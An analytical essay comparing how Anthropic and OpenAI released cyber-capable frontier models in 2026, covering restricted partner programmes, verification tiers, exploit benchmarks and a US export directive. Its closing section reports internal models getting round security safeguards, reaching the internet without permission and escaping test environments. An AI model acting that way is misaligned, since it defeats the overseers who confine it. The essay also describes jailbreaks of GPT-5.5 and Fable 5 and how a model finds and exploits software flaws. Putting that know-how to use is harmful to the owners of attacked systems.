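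Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at attacking software, and stated that the risk from new biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. It treated a later model, Claude Opus 5, as having CB-1 ability, rather than saying it could not rule that ability out, and applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8. In little more than a year, the company had gone from suspecting the ability to assuming it, while the kind of protection had hardly changed. This is what a safeguards-based approach should look like if the classifiers work as well as Anthropic believes; otherwise, the company has become used to a risk that it once found alarming.

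The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, which cover far more than biology, rank the companies in much the same order as the episodes of 2025 would suggest. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and DeepSeek failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful.

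### Whether open models cancel the benefit

If Claude or ChatGPT refuses, an attacker can download an open model instead. Removing its refusals takes some skill, but Wallace and colleagues note that others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a novice can skip that step. On this view, the closed-model companies' safeguards mostly inconvenience honest biologists, whose questions the monitors sometimes block.

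Defenders of the safeguards reply that open models lag behind, so a company that guards its newest model denies attackers whatever that model can do and the open ones can't. In 2025 this lag was short, at least on question sets. DeepSeek released its updated R1 in late May, about six weeks after OpenAI's o3. With a web browser, R1 scored only 3 to 5 points lower on SecureBio's tests than the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which was about level with o3. The gap may be wider on longer tasks, because newer closed models have improved most at sustained work. But if a safeguard protects a lead of only a few months, DNA suppliers and health authorities gain only those months to prepare.

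A second reply, based on marginal risk, is that a guarded closed model adds almost no danger if open models already offer nearly the same help. This supports releasing the model, but the same reasoning would also excuse releasing it without safeguards. Safeguards are still worth having because a company can monitor the users of a model it hosts. According to OpenAI, a serious attempt would take weeks or months of questions, and each question gives the company a chance to notice the user and report them to the police. Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no such trail, but has to find suitable hardware and use a weaker assistant. Amateurs, whom the thresholds mainly concern, are the most likely to use the hosted service because it is more convenient.

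The lag also matters less if the dangerous level of capability is lower than the companies think. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that the models of the time already raised the risk. If they are right, part of the danger came with weights that people have since copied many times, and no safeguard on a newer product can undo it. The objection is therefore strong for abilities that open models already have but weak for those that only the newest closed models have. Each stronger open release permanently moves some abilities from the second group to the first, so the decision to publish weights matters more than any difference between Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's.

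## Finding software flaws, April 2026: Anthropic's short list and OpenAI's tiers

By April 2026 Anthropic was willing to sell models that might help with biological weapons, as long as they had classifiers to block misuse. But it would not rely on classifiers for Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack software, and it gave the model to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI relied on classifiers in both fields and added identity checks for customers who wanted fewer refusals.

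Software is the harder field to guard. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it, for instance to take over the machine. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and they often write exploits to learn which flaws are urgent. Attackers ask a model for the same things. A classifier that processes only the request often can't distinguish attackers from defenders, so the company also needs to know something about who is asking.

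### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, lists eleven launch partners. Seven are large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco) and two are security companies (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. After the free use, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

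Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. It planned to test these safeguards first on a weaker Claude Opus model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worried about large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks in 2026.

This worry came from tests by Anthropic's security researchers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Copies of the model then searched the highest-ranked files, with little more instruction than to find a vulnerability. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Within weeks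 the researchers had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible, but not the beginning. An attacker could choose a beginning so far away that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD then treated that number as both below one limit and above another. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

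Anthropic was more concerned about exploits than about the flaws themselves. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned vulnerabilities in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked it to look for vulnerabilities overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the model's skill at developing exploits one of the primary reasons for the restricted release.

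### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. It verified individual applicants from a photo of a government-issued ID, then gave them models that refused fewer security questions. On 14 April it announced that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers for users willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence.

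The large numbers refer to the whole programme. Most members got existing models with fewer refusals, and only the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) describes it as a variant of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work. The model refused less often and could analyse a finished program without the source code. Because it was so permissive, OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

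Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had joined the programme. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing partners. OpenAI offered $10 million in credits, a tenth of Anthropic's sum. So both companies started with a vetted group for their most permissive models.

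The two companies differed much more in what they offered everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 for general use on 23 April, and on 7 May it set out three levels of access, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with a vulnerability that was already public. The default GPT-5.5 will not write an exploit for it, but offers a scanner that finds affected software. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and tests it on a practice server, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live target.

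OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI meant it to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Verified users of ordinary GPT-5.5 still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or breaking into other people's systems.

### Whether the models were equally capable

When OpenAI announced its tiers on 14 April, it had no public model that matched Mythos Preview. The gap hardly showed on isolated tasks. UC Today noted that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) apprentice-level problems, about the same as GPT-5.4. The gap appeared in long attacks, which AISI tested on a simulated company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude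 Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so.

GPT-5.5 nearly closed this gap. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 narrower tasks at four levels of difficulty. On expert tasks, AISI measured an average success rate of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, with overlapping error margins. The Decoder reported that the two were on a par. AISI had measured 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks in its first report, so a difference of a few points means little. GPT-5.5 also finished the simulated attack in two of ten runs.

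The comparison shifted again in May, when AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished the simulated attack in six of ten runs, against three for GPT-5.5. With only ten runs each, chance could easily produce a gap of three. Anterola and colleagues cite a gap of six to two, which compares the newer checkpoint with GPT-5.5's first result. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, involving industrial control systems.

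*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a larger test designed by academics with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, measures exploits more directly. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each one, the researchers gave the model an input that triggered the flaw and two hours to turn it into an attack. To succeed, the model had to retrieve a secret it could reach only by running code it had no permission to run. The researchers then repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses.

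| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step attack, first results (runs completed out of 10) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The same attack in May, with a newer Mythos checkpoint | – | 3 | 6 |
| ExploitGym, exploits of the given flaw | 54 | 120 | 157 |
| ExploitGym, secrets captured through any flaw | 65 | 210 | 226 |
| ExploitGym, exploits that still worked with defences on | 3 | 21 | 45 |

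With defences off, GPT-5.5 was much closer to Mythos Preview than to GPT-5.4, and it beat Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel by 22 exploits to 12. With defences on, Mythos Preview had more than twice as many working exploits as GPT-5.5, which matters more because real systems use such defences. On another test, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the JavaScript engine for 21 of 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that no other model did this even once with the standard setup.

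Some of Mythos Preview's lead may come from the way it was tested. Anthropic ran the model's ExploitGym trials itself. Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical. Each model had only one attempt per flaw. But when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still finding new exploits after the first two, so the two-hour limit probably understated its ability.

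None of these tests reproduces a real attack. AISI started the model inside a simulated network with no active defenders and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. ExploitGym gave the model a flaw to start from and did not cover Windows machines or phones. The tests are therefore better evidence of which model was stronger than of what either could do to a well-defended bank.

They also measured models without the filters that public users would face. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters stopped every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88.2% of them before the model took any action. Someone who signed up for GPT-5.5 on 23 April therefore did not get the ability that scored 120 unless they could get past the filters.

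Unequal capability explains the companies' different release approaches well on 14 April, but less well after 23 April. By then OpenAI was selling a model that equalled Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks, though not at defeating modern defences, and Anthropic was not selling a model at that level. The strongest Claude models on general sale were far behind. Opus 4.6 had 15 successes on ExploitGym, and the newer Opus 4.7 had 7, as it often stopped early because it classified a flaw as impossible to exploit.

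### What the companies' own rules required

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe in the areas the policy did cover to be low. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic said the decision to restrict Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for regulators, which counts a billion dollars of damage from a single incident as catastrophic. A cyberattack could do that much damage, but Anthropic did not cite that framework as the reason for the restriction either.

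The restriction was therefore a choice, which makes it somewhat better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders value than obedience to a rule would be. A company may follow its own published rule mainly because breaking it would be embarrassing. But a choice also leaves more room for other motives, and the same people can reverse it without amending any policy. Anthropic named better safeguards as a condition for selling such models widely but did not specify a test they would have to pass, so outsiders could not determine in April when the restriction ought to end.

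OpenAI's framework did apply. In March, GPT-5.4 had become its first general-purpose model with the precautions for "High" cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Models at that level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, according to a later OpenAI system card. That wording does not require a list of partners, or even identity checks. OpenAI could, and did, release a "High" model to everyone after judging the safeguards sufficient.

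A higher level, "Critical", applies to a model that can, without human help, turn previously unknown flaws into working exploits of every severity for many hardened real-world systems. To test GPT-5.5 against this definition, OpenAI gave it a great deal of computing time to attack widely used, well-protected software. The model produced no working critical-severity exploit against any of the programs in their standard configuration, so OpenAI rated it "High".

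The AI commentator Zvi quotes these results in *GPT 5.5* and considers Mythos Preview "Critical". There is a good case for this. Carlini and colleagues describe a browser exploit in which the model chained four vulnerabilities and broke out of two layers of protection, and an attack on the FreeBSD operating system that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of the machine. But in outside tests, Mythos Preview could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an enclosure that confines a program. OpenAI's definition also requires exploits "of all severity levels in many" such systems, and people could disagree about what counts as "many".

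If Zvi is right, OpenAI's rules would have placed Mythos Preview in a higher category than any model OpenAI released that spring, while Anthropic's rules had no category for it. The two April decisions would then conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI, by its own tests, had no model like Mythos Preview to sell to the public.

### Time to patch or tools for more defenders

The best argument for Anthropic's short list is that AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. By 7 April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic hired security professionals to check serious reports before sending them on, so that false alarms would not overwhelm maintainers. The professionals gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the first 198 reports. Maintainers then had up to 135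 days before Anthropic would publish the details. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale in April, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws months before the fixes arrived.

Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzers did. Fuzzers are programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. People once feared that they would help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers worried about the transition, when attackers might gain more if laboratories released their models carelessly.

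A short list can also protect people who are not on it. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, the repair also reaches hospitals and small firms outside Project Glasswing. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. More patches still had to be written, tested and installed to fix them.

Attackers were already experimenting with AI, and existing models could already help find vulnerabilities, so OpenAI argued that defenders outside a small circle needed better tools at once. Many of these defenders look after software that no Glasswing partner makes, or networks with bad settings that a Microsoft patch won't correct. OpenAI pointed to Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, which had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws since its recent launch. The tool achieved this with models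 weaker than Mythos Preview, which supports the view that wide access can matter as much as raw ability.

OpenAI also objected that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it wanted clear criteria that software could eventually apply automatically. The objection has some force, because Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access to Mythos Preview gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access, but small security companies had no comparable route at the launch.

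The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. Criminals can also steal an approved account, so from 1 June OpenAI required members with access to its most permissive models to use stronger login protection. OpenAI also departed from its own principle at the highest tiers, where a mistake would do the most harm. There it relied most on its own judgment, giving GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber to limited groups after extra vetting.

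The two sides disagree most about how long a head start can last. Cheng and colleagues predicted on 22 May that models of the Mythos class would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, but GPT-5.5 had been on sale since 23 April. The prediction makes sense if they meant models that equal Mythos Preview at building exploits, or models without effective filters. GPT-5.5's release also meant that the head start Anthropic wanted for its partners depended partly on how well OpenAI's filters worked. Effective filters could give defenders both the time Anthropic wanted and the wide access OpenAI wanted, but if the filters failed, an attacker whom Anthropic shut out could turn to GPT-5.5.

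### Safeguards, computing power and publicity

Anthropic said it was waiting because its safeguards were not ready. It had classifiers for cyber misuse, but was not yet confident enough in them to release this model. The classifiers sorted requests into three groups: those that are almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm; risky ones with some honest uses, such as writing exploits; and ordinary security work, such as looking for flaws. For Glasswing partners, the classifiers only monitored requests, because blocking them would have stopped the partners' work. In later models for the public, Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second.

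OpenAI had been developing safeguards against cyber misuse for longer, starting with dedicated safety training in GPT-5.2 and adding further safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. On 14 April it predicted that versions of these safeguards would also be good enough for more powerful future models. Nine days later it released the first of those models with what OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its "strongest set of safeguards to date".

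The evidence for that prediction is mixed. ExploitGym shows that the filters stop people who simply ask. But in six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times and released the model without AISI's confirmation that the final safeguards worked. According to the system card passages Zvi quotes, AISI could not check them because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

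Six hours of expert work is a real obstacle for an amateur but a small one for a government or an organised gang. OpenAI can also close accounts it catches, so a jailbreak may not last long. Even so, the safeguards differed partly because the two companies wanted different amounts of proof before a release. Anthropic held its model back until it could test new safeguards on a weaker one, while OpenAI accepted safeguards that outside testers had broken and had not been able to retest. This is closer to a difference in safety culture than anything in the two companies' written rules. However, if the exploit tests are right, GPT-5.5 was also the less dangerous model, and a company can reasonably demand less proof when the risk is smaller.

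Anthropic's terms fit the security explanation better than a shortage of computing power, though a shortage would also explain a short list, since Mythos Preview was expensive to use. Anthropic could have dealt with a shortage by charging more or limiting each customer's use. Instead, it chose partners for the importance of their software and restricted them to security work, neither of which would save much computing power. It also offered up to $100 million in free use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at the list price. A shortage may still have made the decision easier, and Anthropic's announcement gave no figures for its capacity.

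Government pressure is a less well-supported explanation in the April case. Anthropic said it had discussed the model with US officials, and OpenAI said in May that conversations with federal and state security leaders had informed its approach. Neither company said officials had asked for its particular release terms.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" in a podcast interview, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people that a bomb is about to fall on them and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands. He was talking about a competitor a day before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so he had his own reasons to make a restricted model look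 like a sales trick.

He was right that the restriction attracted attention. The publicity had started before the launch, when a draft blog post leaked from Anthropic's badly configured website system. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the company warned in the draft of models that would exploit vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond. Outsiders also had to take much of the evidence on trust in April, since Anthropic could not describe thousands of unpatched flaws without helping attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so readers could later confirm that it had not invented or altered them.

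But the danger was real. AISI and ExploitBench found an advance over earlier models, the kind that OpenAI's critics in 2019 had said GPT-2 lacked. OpenAI itself kept GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public in the same month. The $100 million in Altman's joke was also the value of the access Anthropic was giving away, though it would charge for further use.

A warning can be both true and profitable, so the publicity matters mainly because it made up for some of what Anthropic gave up. The company gave up sales to the public, but it gained fame and closer relations with some of the largest buyers of AI. This trade favored Anthropic most in the first two weeks, when nobody else sold a comparable model. From 23 April, customers whom Anthropic turned away could buy GPT-5.5, and each further week of restraint cost Anthropic more and brought it less attention.

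## After the rival's launch, June to December 2026: did the restriction last?

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks, until 9 June 2026. For almost seven of those weeks, customers could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead. Anthropic therefore gave the public access sooner after a rival's launch than Google did after ChatGPT's. But it still withheld the ability that had worried it in April, and by October its public models refused more security work than they had in the spring.

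### From 200 partners to everyone

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. The new members came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields largely missing from the first list, such as power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in.

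This was still a partner-only release. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such tools eventually, but wrote that general access would require safeguards it had "yet to develop". A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to those who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Flagged requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5.

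Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a wide band of requests that are probably innocent. This band is a safety margin, so a user who gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches nothing dangerous. As a result, Fable 5 turns away many programmers with ordinary questions.

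Fable 5's safeguards did well in early tests. Bug bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. The institute's experts had broken GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, so Fable 5's were probably stronger, though the two tests may not have been equally demanding. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. It admitted that this had "real costs" in its dealings with customers.

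### Why Anthropic opened in June

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering no safeguards sufficient to releasing the model publicly. But the release was consistent with Anthropic's April announcement that it hoped to sell such models widely once its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic also seems to have tried the new safeguards on weaker Opus models first, as planned. Opus 4.6 had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests, but Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did, and security professionals could apply to have them relaxed.

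Anthropic's existing plan explains why it opened access at all, but not why it did so in June, because the April announcement gave no date. Anthropic says it chose June because the safeguards were ready. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

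That explanation is hard to reconcile with the announcement of 2 June, in which Anthropic said that the necessary safeguards did not exist yet. The last test results may have arrived that week, but Anthropic more likely changed what it required. On 2 June it described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards are strong but imprecise. Anthropic accepted imprecise safeguards, which mostly hurt honest users, to release sooner, and it said openly that it had tuned them this way to launch "both safely and quickly".

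Competition from GPT-5.5 would explain the hurry. Anthropic moved the extra staff to safeguards about two weeks or more after OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale, about when one would expect a response. GPT-5.5 also made Anthropic's standard easier to meet. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published three days after the launch, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This is an argument from marginal risk, so the standard depends on what rivals already sell.

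However, Anthropic was not simply matching OpenAI, which by May was offering help to verified security professionals. In June, Anthropic told Axios that it had no clear timeline for such a programme, and it took four more months to let security teams in general apply for Mythos-class models.

Revenue is the other obvious motive. Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens that Fable 5 read and $50 for every million it wrote, which was double what Opus 4.8 cost but less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Nolan noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch. A new flagship model helps a company that is about to sell shares, but a disaster with that model would hurt it badly, so the filing also gave Anthropic a reason to be careful.

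The launch terms are also mixed evidence on whether Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for lack of computing power. Computing power was short in June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until it had more capacity. Yet it still released the model generally and used price to limit demand, so the shortage did not force it to limit access to a short list of users. But the much lower price suggests that the new model was cheaper to run, which may have made a general release practical for the first time.

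The plan and the safeguards best explain the form of the June release, and GPT-5.5 and the prospect of revenue probably explain its speed. That form also meant the remaining restriction cost Anthropic little revenue. More than 95% of sessions never triggered the classifiers, so Anthropic could sell nearly everything customers wanted and withhold only the dangerous part. Between April and June it had given up those sales too, so the earlier restriction is better evidence of caution than the later one.

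### The Commerce Department's directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press report that Broadband Breakfast ran as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

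The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that this was a narrow jailbreak that led only to routine defensive work. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It warned that recalling models for jailbreaks like this one would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

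If the tests are right, the objection is sound, because a jailbreak adds little danger when it produces only what weaker models provide without one. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while it was losing sales. The government's side is even harder to assess. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government did not publish the order, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials may have known of something worse than the Amazon report, or they may have been reacting to a new kind of product without an established way to judge it.

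Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

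As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has a commercial interest in low scores and helped write the scale, but even a rough common measure would have let both sides discuss in June how serious a jailbreak was as well as whether one existed.

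### OpenAI's short list

On the day the government let Mythos 5 return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model yet, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Sol had improved most at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI wrote that it believed in broad access and planned a general release within weeks, but was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

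About 20 organisations received access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. That was fewer than half as many as Anthropic had chosen for Mythos Preview in April. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer first, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

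For a few days at the turn of the month, the two companies' positions were therefore reversed. Anyone in most of the world could use Fable 5, while OpenAI's newest model was available only to a shorter list of partners than Anthropic's had ever been. Judging the companies' safety cultures by their release terms would have led to the opposite conclusion from April, although neither company's values had obviously changed in eleven weeks. OpenAI had restricted its model after an official request and said publicly that it would have preferred wider terms.

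The directive also makes Anthropic's later decisions harder to interpret. From June onwards, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government. When it moved slowly after that, the reason may have been its own caution, officials' reluctance, or its experience of having to switch off a product three days after launch.

### Three tiers of verified access

On 21 August, Anthropic let more defenders use Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. Companies on its Enterprise plan could have the model scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, and makers of other security products could build it into their tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model freely. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested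 repairs cannot ask for an exploit. The company wrote that its goal had "always been to expand" such access, which is consistent with what it said in April.

On 6 October, Anthropic opened direct access to its Mythos models to anyone who could pass its checks. Until then, its Cyber Verification Program had a single level, which relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. The program now had three tiers, and each included Mythos models.

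| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | About two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | About two weeks, longer when demand is high |
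| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | No target |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to provide a government-issued photo ID and may also require a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access must show that its real business is attacking systems with permission, for example through accreditation as a testing firm or credit for a published vulnerability. It must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. In all tiers, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service.

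These terms resemble the three levels of access that OpenAI set out in May. Both companies now offered a guarded model to everyone, loosened the safeguards for people who verified their identity, and limited the most dangerous uses to a small group. Anthropic had moved most of the way from partner-only release to tiered access, while OpenAI had changed very little apart from restricting GPT-5.6 Sol.

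Some differences remained, mostly as one would expect from April. Anthropic's lowest tier lets users confirm that a flaw is real, but only organisations can join the tier that covers exploit development, which OpenAI had opened to verified defenders. An independent researcher could therefore get less help from Anthropic in October than from OpenAI in May. OpenAI also built separate, more permissive models for its highest tiers, whereas Anthropic gives everyone the same underlying model and changes only what the classifiers block. This makes no difference to customers who pass the checks, but a reliable jailbreak of Fable would give everyone else the full strength of Mythos, so Anthropic depends more on its classifiers.

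Anthropic also tightened the cyber restrictions on its public models. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its generally available models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, as conservative enough to "block most cyber work", though users could still have their code reviewed and known problems patched. In April, the strongest Claude on general sale had lacked most of these blocks or had only just received them. Ordinary customers' access to cyber abilities therefore became more restricted over the same six months in which the list of partners grew from short to long.

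Anthropic opened the tiers even though the danger had not passed. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission, with free security scans for open-source projects and on-site engineers for the operators of power grids and water systems. It acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk sufficiently. That admission supports OpenAI's view that a small group of defenders can't do the work alone, though it doesn't show that a wide release in April would have been safe.

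By late November Anthropic had repeated the arrangement with two more generations of models. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, but only vetted security teams and life scientists could use Mythos 5.2, which cost a third as much as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 76.3% for that model and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a test of cyberattack scenarios, but the two laboratories' scores come from different tasks, so they do not show which model is stronger.

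### The autumn delays

In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped their test environments over the summer, and some had broken into real systems, Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

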